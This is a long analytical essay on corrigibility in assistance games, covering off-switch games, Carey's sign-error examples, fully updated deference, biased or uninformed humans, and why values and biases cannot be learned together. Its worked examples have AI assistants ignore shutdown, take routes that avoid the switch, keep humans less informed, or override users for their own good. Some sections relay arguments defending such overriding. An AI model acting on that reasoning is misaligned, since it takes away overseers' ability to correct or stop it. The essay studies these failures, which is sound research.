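The assistant probably could not discover the missing bias from the evenings alone, because a woman who says yes 78% of the time behaves exactly as a noisy-rational person would if the snack were worth +2.5 to her. Milli and colleagues think it almost certain that an assistant's models of human preferences and behaviour will be incorrect somewhere. They simulated a different kind of omission, in which the assistant's reward function lacked some of the features the human cared about. This assistant obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than one that followed every order. An assistant whose reward function had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to but eventually reached the best possible performance.

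In a sense, the snack assistant also lacks a feature for the time of day at which she decides. With that feature, it could fit her morning and evening choices separately and would learn to respect a cancellation at breakfast, but it would still be wrong about what is good for her in the evening.

The growth of confidence is the most reliable step in the argument, because the formula for σ² contains the assumed noise level, the number of evenings and the probability of a yes, and nothing in it depends on whether the model of her is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident assistant will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They illustrated the second problem with a simulated designer who builds an assistant for customers with varying preferences. The assistant produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what its evidence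 justified. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to ask but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. A developer could therefore force the snack assistant's variance to stay above 10, but the assistant would produce less value in every case where it had inferred the reward correctly.

As the assistant grows more confident about its objective, it has less reason to defer to the human, even if it trusts her completely. But its confidence gives it a reason to bypass her only if it thinks she can err. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives two conditions for deference. The assistant must have calibrated uncertainty about its objective, and it must treat the human's interventions as sufficiently rational signals of that objective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the human as only boundedly rational and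 also finds that the assistant must be uncertain about her preferences to leave the switch alone. How much uncertainty it needs depends on how fallible it thinks she is, as in the hotel-booking example.

The off-switch result was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from specifying the right reward function. Neth concludes that once answers can mislead, whether the assistant defers depends on its initial beliefs about the reward, which are presumably just as hard to specify. The snack assistant is arguably worse off, since its initial beliefs were harmless and its confidence came from the data.

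The last step holds only if she was right to stop the assistant, and that is disputable in the snack case. Someone who sides with the evening self would say the assistant gave her what she wanted. The signalling-game paper allows for a person who can't rank two options, either because her reasoning is limited or because she has several utility functions in mind, and the snacker may be such a person.

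The walker on the cliff path is a cleaner case. She underestimated the risk of falling, and the assistant concluded from her choices that she hardly minded a fall. Suppose a ranger now tells her the true risk, and she orders the assistant to turn back. The order is right by her own values, and no earlier or later self disagrees with it. But if the assistant has assigned no penalty to a fall, it estimates that the cliff is worth 3 more to her than the forest. At a noise level of 2, it would expect her to order it back by mistake 18% of the time. After enough walks, it will treat her order as a mistake.

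### A sign error and a hard-coded switch

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives a well-known formal example of an assistance-game system ignoring its off switch. The assistant chooses between a safe job, worth 1 to the human, and a risky job, worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky job is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ, but the assistant has to learn it from her orders.

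There is also a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so the assistant values the risky job at 2 + 52θ. That is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so a faulty assistant takes the risky job whatever she orders. In 5% of games the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, and she loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to her average. Even if every other game goes as well as it can, her average is about −1.05.

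Carey then adds an off switch, which the human can use after the assistant has started the risky job but before the result. As in value learning generally, the assistant treats the order to shut down as evidence about θ and decides how to respond. A faulty assistant thinks that carrying on is worth at least 2 and that stopping is worth 0, and no evidence about θ can reverse that ranking. The expected value of the game therefore stays negative, whatever strategy the human follows.

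In the next version, the assistant is hard-coded to stop whenever she orders it to, and it uses its own judgment otherwise. She can now order the safe job, then order a shutdown if the assistant takes the risky one anyway. A working assistant earns her 1 and a faulty one earns her 0, so she gets 0.9 on average.

The hard-coded switch works only if the assistant can't avoid it. Carey's following games let it finish the risky job by a route on which she has no chance to press the switch. A faulty assistant takes that route, because it knows that she occasionally presses by mistake, and the average is negative again. Carey tries to remove the motive by paying the assistant for shutting down:

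- A large fixed payment makes every assistant shut down, including the ones that work, and the game is worth 0.
- A payment equal to what the assistant expects from carrying on (an approach called utility indifference) makes the outcome depend on trifles. If avoiding the switch costs the assistant 0.01, it lets her stop it, and if avoiding the switch earns it 0.01, it doesn't.

The error in these games is in the reward function, not the result of human bias. Carey's human gives the best order more than 99% of the time, and the assistant knows this. If the human is systematically biased, the assistant may instead have the right form of reward function but the wrong model of the person. Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same problems and wrong discount rates would cause related ones, but doesn't work out a case with a biased human.

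The theorems stop applying to the snack example for the same reason that they stop applying to Carey's games. Milli and colleagues' guarantee that an assistant does at least as well as it would by following orders assumes that its belief about θ is correct given the evidence. A wrong reward function breaks that assumption in Carey's games, and a wrong model of the human breaks it in the snack example. In both cases the assistant's belief doesn't converge on the truth, so departing from the human's orders can make her worse off.

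Carey's faulty assistant can't represent the possibility that the risky job is harmful, so no number of orders would correct it. The snack assistant's fault is less severe because after ten evenings it still assigns about a 5% probability to the snack being bad for her, and enough morning cancellations would correct its estimate.

Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism shouldn't depend on everything else in the system being right. He would prefer a small module that the assistant has no incentive to remove and whose code developers can verify. He thinks such a system could be described within the assistance-game framework.

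### Watching instead of asking

In the off-switch game, the human's use of the switch is the only source of information about what she wants, a limitation Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in their conclusion. If there were other sources, the assistant might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, turned this into a general objection to Russell's approach. They call this objection the problem of fully updated deference.

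Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and relays an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell. The assistant's uncertainty gives it a reason to accept shutdown, since humans acting without it will probably achieve more of the true reward than it would by acting on a guess. But by its own estimate, it would do even better to refuse shutdown, keep studying people until it has learned everything it can about the reward, and then pursue the reward it has inferred. If its method of learning about people is faulty, that inferred reward may be terrible, and the assistant will have no further reason to listen.

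The snack example shows the ordering of the options. Suppose that at the start the assistant's belief about the snack has mean 2.5 and standard deviation 5. It then compares:

| Option | Value by the assistant's estimate |
|---|---|
| Order at once | 2.50 |
| Ask once and do as she says | 3.15 |
| Watch until it knows the snack's value, then decide | 3.49 |

Asking is better than ordering, as the off-switch result predicts, but watching is better than both if it doesn't reduce the payoff. The estimate of 3.49 for watching assumes that it reveals the truth. Instead, the evenings the assistant watches lead it to infer that ordering is worth +2.5, so it orders, and her actual payoff is −5.

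Russell replied that the objection misreads the proposal. An assistant could become certain of a terrible reward function only if its designers had given the true one a probability of zero at the start, and they should never do that. Even if they did, a reward function that gave people 99.9% of what they could have had would probably still serve them far better than their unaided efforts. He sees no problem with the assistant continuing to watch if watching is guaranteed to be harmless. If it might do harm, for instance by blocking a railway line, watching is itself an action the assistant should ask about.

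Yudkowsky answered that the assistant doesn't need to be certain. It stops learning when it expects no further evidence that would settle its remaining doubts, and it can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He also expects any learning rule people currently know how to write down to end up far from human values. The crux in the post is whether the assistant could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

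Systematic bias matters to that crux because it can lead an assistant to a wrong answer without a strange prior. The snack assistant initially gave the true value, −5, a reasonable probability, but moved away from that value because it misread the evidence. Russell's condition on the prior is therefore not enough, and the assistant's model of the human has to meet a similar condition. But the evidence from the last section doesn't support Yudkowsky's expectation that every such error is disastrous. In the simulations by Hong and colleagues, small errors in the model of the human went with small errors in the inferred reward, which is roughly the situation Russell has in mind with his 99.9%.

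Russell also objected to the complaint that learning preferences merely moves the difficulty up a level because someone still has to write the learning rule. He compared the problem to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down a correct algorithm is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that this is progress towards an AI that nobody needs to stop, but denied that it is progress towards one that lets people stop it, because an assistant with a faulty rule will defend the results of that rule. The disagreement matters much less if the assistant's model of people is right, since an assistant that has learned everything will then know what they want, and its refusals to stop will mostly do them good.

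### More rounds and longer plans

The one-decision game leaves out other reasons for ignoring a switch, and they don't all lead to the same kind of failure. Suppose an assistant can propose a delivery on each of 30 mornings, and switching it off ends the arrangement for good. On the first morning it proposes doughnuts and the human presses the switch. The assistant infers only that she doesn't want doughnuts. It thinks fruit is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to her each morning, and it trusts her to say which. If it stays on and proposes fruit from the next day, it expects a total of 14.5 over the remaining 29 mornings, compared with 0 if it shuts down. So it ignores the switch even though the human is perfectly rational.

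This is a failure of corrigibility, but a mild one. The assistant doesn't order the doughnuts. It does nothing that day and asks about something else the next. A simple fix is to give her a third answer meaning "not this, but stay on". If she still presses the switch, she is saying that she wants nothing else either, and an assistant that trusts her judgment then has no reason to continue.

Longer games are harder when humans are fallible. A plan for a month of meals is harder to judge than a single snack, so an assistant should expect the human to make more mistakes in judging the plan, and by the boundary on β it will defer to her less readily. Breaking the plan into small steps can help if each step is easier to judge, but few people could tell from one clause of a loan agreement whether the loan was a good idea. Asking about many small steps also takes up her time. An assistant that accounts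 for this will skip any question whose Δ is smaller than the value of the time it takes. She would often want it to, as when a household robot would otherwise ask permission to rinse each plate.

These assistants tend to fail cautiously, by pausing, asking again, or taking small actions they are fairly sure about. They may still obey a direct order to stop. That suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and asking which departures from it are dangerous. The snack assistant's failure is worse because it does what she would have refused. The doughnut assistant still treats her refusal as good evidence, whereas under the snack assistant's model her refusal is probably a slip. An assistant with a wrong model of the human therefore may not fail cautiously.

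### Trusting her at the switch

The argument fails if the assistant is convinced that the human never errs at the switch. By Theorem 1, Δ is then never negative, wherever the assistant's belief about the reward came from and however inaccurate it is, so the assistant waits. An assistant that has wrongly settled on a reward of +2.5 for the snack will still show her the order, and when she cancels, it will conclude at once that the snack is bad for her.

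The incentive to ask is small, though. After ten evenings, when the variance is 2.3, an assistant that completely trusts her decision at the switch expects to gain about 0.03 by asking. After a hundred evenings, it expects to gain about a hundred-millionth of a unit, and taking even a second of her attention would outweigh that. If the assistant has ruled out the true reward altogether, as in Carey's games, it expects the same value from asking as from acting.

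Complete trust also has to include trust in what she knows, as the file-deletion example showed. Garber and colleagues found that an assistant always defers to someone better informed and never to someone less informed. Between those extremes, they warn, simple measures to encourage deference, such as telling the human more or the assistant less, can reduce it.

For most people the belief would be false, and designers would have to instil it deliberately. Neth gives two reasons to doubt this plan. It may not be feasible, depending on how developers train the assistant. An assistant that gives no probability to misleading signals would also be bad at tasks that depend on understanding people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, so developers would be unlikely to use it for anything important. The snack example raises another problem. The assistant has to believe that she slips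 in the evenings, to explain why she sometimes says no, but that she never slips at the switch. If she approves the order on Monday and cancels it on Tuesday, the assistant has to conclude that the value of the snack changed overnight.

Deference also protects her only as far as her own judgment is sound. If the assistant shows her the order in the evening, when the snack tempts her, she approves it 78% of the time and gets −3.9 on average, barely better than with an assistant that never asks.

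In Wängberg and colleagues' analysis, whether the assistant defers depends on how sure it is of its own judgment and of the human's. They treat an irrational human as acting on a utility function that differs from her real one, which is close to a systematic bias. But when an assistant learns from a biased person, its judgment isn't independent of hers, because it is built from her choices. The snacker's assistant has this problem, but the self-driving car is right to ignore the toddler because its knowledge that she should get to preschool safely came from a source other than her choices.

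The four cases below apply this to the snack, after the assistant has watched ten evenings and concluded that the snack has positive value. The figures show the woman's average payoff from one order. If she is reliable at the switch, she always cancels because the snack is bad for her. If she is biased at the switch, she decides in the evening whether to cancel.

| What the assistant believes about her | She is reliable at the switch | She is biased at the switch |
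|---|---|---|
| She never errs at the switch | It asks and she cancels: 0 | It asks and she usually approves: −3.9 |
| She errs at random (β = 2) | It orders without asking, although she would have cancelled: −5 | It orders without asking, although she would sometimes have cancelled: −5 |

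## What changes when the assistant knows the bias

The assistant that watched the snacker falsely believed either that she never errs at the switch or that she errs at random. Suppose it knows instead that she counts everything in the future at half its value. From how often she says yes, it can work out that the snack looks worth +2.5 to her in the evening and −2.5 in the morning. In the evening she counts all of the pleasure and half of the harm, and in the morning she counts half of each, so the difference of 5 must be half the pleasure. The pleasure is therefore 10, the harm is 15, and the snack is worth −5. The assistant stops ordering snacks, and she gets 0 instead of −5.

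When the assistant knows the bias, the bias no longer corrupts its belief about the reward. In the simulations from *Human irrationality*, a known bias could even make behaviour more informative. But knowing the bias gives the assistant a new reason to distrust her decisions at the switch. In the evening she would approve the snack 78% of the time, so the assistant does better by not asking her then. If she asks for the snack herself, the assistant has a reason to refuse.

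### A human with a shifted threshold

More generally, suppose the human makes no random slips but allows an action only if U is above some threshold b, which the assistant knows. She is rational if b = 0. A positive b makes her too cautious, so she refuses some actions that would be good for her, and a negative b makes her too permissive. The threshold b is the earlier shift S with its sign reversed, because someone who acts on U + S allows an action when U is above −S.

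Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define Δ for any rule by which the human might decide, so the threshold rule can go straight in. Take a belief with a positive mean μ, so that without asking the assistant would act. As with the noisy human, Δ is then minus the average of U in the cases where she presses the switch, times the probability that she presses. For a normal belief this is

Δ = σ·φ(z) − μ·Φ(z), with z = (b − μ)/σ

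where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. With mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1:

| Threshold b | How often she presses the switch | Average U when she presses | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (too permissive) | 7% | −1.44 | 0.096 |
| 0 (rational) | 31% | −0.64 | 0.198 |
| 1 (too cautious) | 69% | −0.01 | 0.006 |
| 1.5 (more cautious still) | 84% | 0.21 | −0.179 |

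Raising the threshold b slightly makes the human refuse a few more actions, each worth about b. Refusing them raises Δ when b is negative, because the actions are harmful, and lowers it when b is positive, because they are good. Δ turns negative near b = 1.02. A permissive human never pushes Δ below zero, however strong her bias, because she stops only harmful actions. If the assistant expects its action to be good, only excess caution by the human can remove its incentive to ask.

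If the mean is −0.5 instead, the assistant's default is to switch itself off. Only excess permissiveness can then remove the incentive, which happens when b falls below about −1.02. The evening snacker is in this position, since the assistant thinks the snack is bad for her and her bias is towards saying yes.

A known bias therefore weakens deference much as noise does, but doesn't always end it. Δ can stay positive but become too small to matter. At b = −2 it is about 0.014, so any penalty for asking larger than that would outweigh it. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) lists penalty-free feedback among the assumptions whose failure could undermine the off-switch result.

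The direction of the bias matters just as much for the hotels. In the analysis by Wängberg and colleagues, the human can have one error rate for good actions and another for bad ones. Rob thinks one hotel is worth anything from −10 to 90 to Alice, and asking a rational Alice gains him 0.5. If she never refuses a good hotel, Rob still gains a little by asking, even if she approves 99% of the bad ones. If she never approves a bad hotel, refusing about 1.2% of the good ones is enough to end Rob's incentive to ask.

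Whether Rob should ask also depends on how Alice's mistakes vary with the stakes. If she refuses any hotel worth less than 9 to her, she errs on 9% of bookings, far more than 1.2%, but Rob still does better by asking because the hotels she wrongly refuses are the ones that would have benefited her least. He stops asking only when her threshold exceeds 10.

Bias and noise can partly offset each other. Suppose the noise level is 1 and the assistant's belief about the action's value has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. If the human is unbiased, the assistant is indifferent between asking and acting (Δ = 0). If she is too permissive by 1, meaning she has an even chance of allowing an action worth −1, Δ rises to about 0.04, because she presses the switch less often and each press is stronger evidence of harm. If she is too cautious by 1, Δ falls to about −0.10.

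### Overriding her for her own good

At b = 1.5, the assistant bypasses the human because it expects her to stop the action 84% of the time, mostly out of habitual caution. Bypassing her raises her average payoff from 0.32 to 0.5, so it is the right choice by the standard of the game.

Many of the refusals the assistant bypasses are correct, though. The action is harmful 31% of the time, and she would stop it in all of those cases, so 37% of her refusals are right by her own true values. Even with a perfect model of her, the assistant can't pick them out, because she refuses a disaster and a modest benefit in the same way. If she could say how strongly she objects, the assistant could correct for her bias exactly by stopping only when her objection was stronger than 1.5. She would then get 0.698, as much as if she had no bias, so much of the harm from a known, constant bias comes from the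 switch having only two positions.

Some defenders of assistance games accept that such an assistant will sometimes refuse to be switched off, and think it should. If a toddler in a rage wishes her parents were dead, parents who cared only about her good would stay alive. By the same reasoning, they argue, an assistant that understands a person's preferences and mistakes has no duty to obey her every order. Milli and colleagues make a similar case formally in their Theorem 3, which says that the best assistant obeys every order only if the human is rational. They add that a self-driving car should still defer to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches to manual mode by accident. They also cite existing software that corrects a predictable kind of error, a program that compensates for network lag by showing a predicted path for a remote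 user's cursor instead of the jittery one.

The usual reply is that the toddler case is right, but developers won't know a person's biases as well as parents know a toddler's. An assistant that estimates the human's threshold at 1.05, just past the boundary, will bypass her for an expected gain of about 0.01. If she actually has no bias, she loses 0.198, about 17 times as much. Milli and colleagues call the gain from sensible disobedience the "autonomy advantage", and warn that it can easily become "rebellion regret" if the assistant's model is wrong.

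The human may also be right when her action looks exactly like her bias. Suppose the self-driving car's owner is a nervous driver who often takes the wheel for no good reason. One night she sees ice that the car's sensors have missed, and she grabs the wheel. The car's model predicts that she would do this on safe roads too, so her action is only weak evidence of danger. If she tries again, the car can explain the second attempt the same way. An assistant that interprets the off switch using its model of the human therefore can't offer what Carey wanted, a shutdown mechanism that works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

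How much this matters depends partly on which mistake is worse. In the example with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, she loses 0.198 if the assistant believes b = 1.5 when she is really unbiased. She loses 0.179 if it believes she is unbiased when b is really 1.5, because it defers when it shouldn't. These losses are nearly equal, so the game gives little reason to err towards obedience. But the game leaves out a reason to do so, which is that people can often try again after wrongly stopping an action but can't always undo an action that went ahead. Neth uses Russell's example of an AI system with a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky orange permanently. If the system is fairly sure people would accept this and thinks their objections might be misleading, it could go ahead without asking.

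Defenders of the approach concede that a slightly wrong model of people could produce a slightly wrong reward function, and that this might be enough for catastrophe. But they doubt that it would happen easily for the worst outcomes. For example, there is overwhelming evidence that people don't want to be murdered, and only a very strange theory of human bias could explain it all away. Critics answer that ordinary behaviour is much weaker evidence about outcomes nobody has faced. A person's behaviour today is compatible with many rankings of distant futures, so an assistant's conclusions about those futures would depend heavily on its model of her. It helps that people can also say what they think of such futures, but the assistant then needs a model of when to believe them.

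The defence is therefore strongest where the bias is familiar and there is plenty of evidence about what people want, as with children and car controls. It is weakest for large, unprecedented and irreversible actions, which are also the ones where people would most want a working off switch.

A different response is to stop weighing deference against the other things a person wants. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of environments in which an agent can be shut down and can tamper with its own reward, no single reward function that the agent maximises can satisfy all five standard criteria for corrigibility. The paper proposes several reward functions in strict order of priority, with those for safety ranked above the task. An assistant built this way could know that its user is too cautious and still obey her. In the example with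 b = 1.5, this would lower her average payoff from 0.5 to 0.32.

### Misleading answers from a rational human

Neth gives two reasons why an assistant might not defer even to a perfectly rational human. The first is that it may not be certain of learning her actual preferences. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might have strategic reasons for giving a misleading answer. Neth also mentions lying and self-deception. He supposes that Rob gets the wrong answer with the same small probability whether or not the hotel is good for her. For the hotel worth between −10 and 90, the limit on that probability is again about 1.2%.

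Neth replies to the complaint that 1.2% may be too pessimistic by arguing that a similar example exists for any probability above zero, if Rob is confident enough in his plan. For a hotel worth between −1 and 99, the limit is about 1 in 10,000. A better microphone would help with any given booking, but it couldn't guarantee that Rob would always ask.

At an error rate of 2%, asking Alice and obeying her is worth about 39.7 to her on average, while booking outright is worth 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding for himself is also worth 40 to Rob, because he would book whatever she said. Neth calls it "cold comfort" that Rob is happy to listen to Alice if he then ignores her. The assistant facing a human with b = 1.5 would also ignore a refusal, since it would still expect the action to be worth 0.21.

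Neth's second reason is that the assistant may prefer not to learn. I. J. Good's theorem about free evidence applies to agents that maximise expected value and are certain they will update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Some other decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one can prefer not to know, because the information might mislead it.

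For example, suppose a booking is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and Alice's answer is right 90% of the time. If Rob asks and follows her answer, he has a 45% chance of getting her 10, a 50% chance of 0 and a 5% chance of −10, which averages 4. But suppose Rob scores each choice by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement multiplied by the cube of its probability. Asking then scores −10 + 10 × 0.95³ + 10 × 0.45³, or about −0.5, so he prefers to do nothing, which scores 0. If he had already asked and heard yes, he would book under the same rule.

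This kind of aversion is fairly harmless in the off-switch game because doing nothing is the safe option there. A Rob who follows the cubing rule may switch himself off when he should have asked, but he won't bypass Alice when an ordinary Rob would have asked. The aversion is more worrying where stopping is itself risky, as it is for a car in the middle of a motorway.

The other condition in Good's theorem is hard to meet. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and Neth argues that any advanced system will assign some probability to its own updating going wrong. However small that probability is, there is some situation in which the agent should refuse free information. Neth doesn't show that these situations are common, or that they would arise at an off switch.

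Neth argues that we can't count on assistants to defer nearly every time, because misleading signals are too common to assume that failures will be rare, and a single failure could be catastrophic. He sees a dilemma for Russell's aim of provably beneficial AI. Strong assumptions about the assistant and its access to human preferences give interesting proofs that may not apply to real systems, while weak assumptions apply widely but prove little. He leaves open whether assumptions in between would work. The threshold example suggests they might, at least for assumptions about the human. If the assistant expects its action to be good, it always has some reason to ask a human whose only error is being too permissive, however permissive she is. A guarantee therefore doesn't need perfect access to her preferences, but it does need a limit on errors in one direction, and that direction depends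 on what the assistant expects.

### A rational human who can't see everything

A person can also make bad decisions at the switch because she lacks information, even if she is unbiased and she and the assistant understand each other. The file-deletion example, in which the assistant ran old code without asking, came from a model that Garber and colleagues call the partially observable off-switch game. Chance first picks a state of the world. The human and the assistant each see a signal that depends on the state, and neither may see all of it. They then make the same moves as in the original off-switch game and receive a shared payoff that depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. The original game is the special case in which the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows.

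One of their examples shows how giving her more information can make the assistant defer less. The human's computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant has written code of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely. She knows something about the version, and only the assistant knows the type. Running the code is worth:

| Version | Type A code | Type B code |
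|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

First suppose she sees only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is for the assistant to always wait and for her to refuse if the digit is 1 and agree if it is 2. This plan is worth 1 on average.

Now suppose she sees the full version number. If the assistant still always asks before running code, her best policy is to refuse only on version 1.0, and the average payoff rises to about 1.17. The average is higher still, about 1.33, if the assistant runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B. Being asked then tells her that the code is type B, so she can refuse on version 1.0 and agree otherwise. Her extra information is most useful when she also knows the type of code, and the assistant can signal the type only by sometimes not asking. As a result, in one case out of six the assistant runs type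 A code on version 1.1, which is worth −2, and she can't stop it.

Letting the assistant tell her the type would solve this. It could then always wait, and their payoff would average about 1.67. Garber and colleagues show that whenever the assistant can pass on everything it has seen, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers. But partial communication can make it defer less. In another of their examples, adding one message to those the assistant can send takes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

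These plans depend on her drawing the right conclusion from being asked, and many people wouldn't. Garber and colleagues therefore also study a human who judges the action only on her own information and never considers why the assistant is asking. They cite experiments suggesting that people who can't coordinate in advance often reason in this limited way. Giving such a human more information can still make the assistant defer less. It can even lower the payoff, which could give the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

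An assistant can easily mistake missing information for bias. In the first version of the example, the human refuses type B code on version 1.1, even though it is worth 3 to her. An assistant that knew the full version number, but not how little of it she could see, might conclude that she is too cautious and learn to discount her refusals. Her caution is reasonable given what she knows, and showing her the rest of the number would correct it. An assistant could also mistake bias for missing information and keep explaining things to someone who already has the information she needs.

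These games are built so that the assistant's bypassing gives the human the highest payoff available. Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing can still be objectionable, because the payoff function is best understood as whichever one comes closest to what she acts to maximise, and it may leave out some of what she cares about. They also say they don't know how often examples like theirs arise in the real world.

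## Whether biases can be learned together with values

The assistant that corrected for the snacker's present bias already knew that she counts the future at half its value. A real assistant would have to learn this from the same behaviour it uses to learn what she wants. Defenders of assistance games usually reply that it can learn her biases and her values together.

Russell (2019) argues in *Human Compatible* that inferring people's preferences from their behaviour requires some knowledge of how they think. His example is Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost a match to the program AlphaGo. Lee played at least one move that made his defeat certain. An observer who assumed that he was rational would conclude that he wanted to lose. To reach the sensible conclusion, that he wanted to win but couldn't calculate the right move, the observer has to know something about how people choose their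 moves. Russell wants researchers to reverse-engineer behaviour to find the underlying preferences. A complete model of human thinking is a long way off, so he suggests identifying the main ways in which people depart from rationality and studying how to learn preferences from behaviour that shows them.

Limited calculation is only one of the ways people depart from rational choice. People also act within layers of commitments that keep them from considering most of their options. Someone halfway through writing a sentence doesn't consider burning down her house for the insurance money, so an observer can't conclude from her continuing to write that she has weighed arson and rejected it. Emotion also affects how people act. If a frustrated mother slaps her ten-year-old and immediately regrets it, an assistant should usually attribute the slap to anger, not to a wish to hurt. Her anger can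 also be evidence of what she values. If she is angry because the child won't do any homework, she probably cares a lot about how the child does at school.

Russell thinks the task is feasible because people already manage some of it, as children do when they work out what their parents value. He admits that people have an advantage, since a child can use her own mind as a model of her mother's and ask what she would have to want to act as her mother does. A machine can't do this, because its mind isn't built like a human one.

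### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an assistant can't learn both a person's biases and her values from her behaviour alone. They call the rule that turns her reward function into her behaviour a planner. It includes her biases, habits and mistakes as well as her good sense. A pair made up of a planner and a reward function is compatible with a person if applying the planner to the reward function produces exactly her behaviour. To learn her errors and values together, the assistant has to pick the right pair out of all the compatible ones.

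Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the assistant knows exactly what the human would do in every situation, which is the best evidence it could have. Any reward function is compatible with this evidence if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the human's actual behaviour. The assistant therefore cannot rule out any reward function from her behaviour. For example, Lee Sedol's games are consistent with his wanting to lose, if we also suppose that he would play the same moves whatever he wanted.

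The assistant can't protect itself by hedging, either. Suppose it must decide whether to order a snack that could be worth anything from −1 to 1. It can lose at most 1, by ordering when the value is −1 or not ordering when it is 1. If it orders with probability q, its average loss is q in the first case and 1 − q in the second, and one of these is always at least a half. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result from earlier work on corrupted rewards, which shows that for any policy, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could.

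They compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. A person's behaviour is a fact, and we can infer from it what would be good for them only by adding an assumption about how the two are related.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists choose among them by preferring simpler ones. The obvious fix is to do the same here and dismiss as far-fetched the theory that Lee Sedol wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. In the standard version of this approach, each extra bit of program length halves the pair's prior probability.

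A description of the person's behaviour is itself a program. Anyone who has a compatible pair can calculate the behaviour by running the planner on the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Three absurd pairs come very close to that minimum:

- She wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever she wanted.
- She wants exactly what she does. Each action she takes scores 1 and every alternative scores 0, and she always takes the highest score available.
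- She hates everything she does, and always takes the lowest score available.

Each absurd pair of biases and values needs only a line or two on top of the description of her behaviour. A pair that people would find reasonable needs much more, because it has to record how strong every bias is in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair also contains choices that her behaviour doesn't determine. Americans and Indians, for example, explain the same actions differently. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that a reasonable pair is more complex, and they state it as a conjecture. If they are right, and the reasonable pair is even 100 bits longer than the absurd ones, a simplicity prior makes it about 10³⁰ times less likely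 than each of them.

The pair with the reversed reward function is provably almost as simple as the true pair. Negating every reward in the true pair, and having the planner flip the sign back before doing anything else, leaves the behaviour unchanged and lengthens the program by a couple of minus signs at most. The program may not be longer at all, because a program that picks the lowest-scoring option is as short as one that picks the highest, and "harm minus pleasure" is as short as "pleasure minus harm".

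These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description, but they would have to know the sensible pair already. Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the problem either. Another idea is to treat biases as good shortcuts for a brain with limited computing power, which would at least restrict the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is extremely hard to do in practice, and it wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

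### The snack, read two ways

The snacker shows that the trouble isn't limited to absurd explanations. In the evening she acts as if the snack were worth +2.5, and in the morning as if it were worth −2.5. Call the pleasure P, the later harm H and the weight she gives to the future w. If she is present-biased, then in the morning, when both are still to come, she acts on w(P − H) = −2.5. The snack's true value is therefore

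P − H = −2.5 / w

This is −5 if w is 0.5, about −3.1 if w is 0.8, and −10 if w is 0.25. It is negative for every w, so an assistant that assumes present bias can conclude that the snack is bad for her without knowing how strong the bias is.

Suppose instead that her evening self is right and her morning self forecasts poorly. After breakfast she can't imagine being hungry, and she expects only half the pleasure she will get. With a pleasure of 10 and a harm of 7.5, the snack looks worth 5 − 7.5 = −2.5 in the morning and 10 − 7.5 = +2.5 in the evening. Its true value is +2.5 however badly she forecasts, because the evening choice alone determines it.

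The table adds two of the stranger kinds of pair. With a noise level of 2, every row predicts that she says yes on 78% of evenings and 22% of mornings:

| How she decides | What she gets from a snack | Its value to her |
|---|---|---|
| She counts everything in the future at half its value | Pleasure 10, later harm 15 | −5 |
| In the morning, she imagines only half of the evening's pleasure | Pleasure 10, later harm 7.5 | +2.5 |
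| She counts the future at half its value and tends to pick whatever looks worse | Displeasure 10, later benefit 15 | +5 |
| She does the same whatever she wants | Nothing | 0 |

The present-biased woman and the poor forecaster even give the snack the same weights, with the pleasure counting for 10 in the evening and 5 in the morning, and the harm counting for 7.5 at both times. Mixtures of the two biases also fit. If she halves the future and also imagines only half of the evening's pleasure, the snack is worth about −1.7.

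Her other choices could make one explanation less plausible. If she also halves the value of an evening concert when she thinks about it at breakfast, a failure to imagine hunger can't be the only cause. But someone who trusts her evening self can say that she underrates evening pleasures in general, and the theorem guarantees that some such explanation will always remain. Asking her which self to trust doesn't obviously help, because she may answer differently at breakfast and after dinner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

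### Obvious choices

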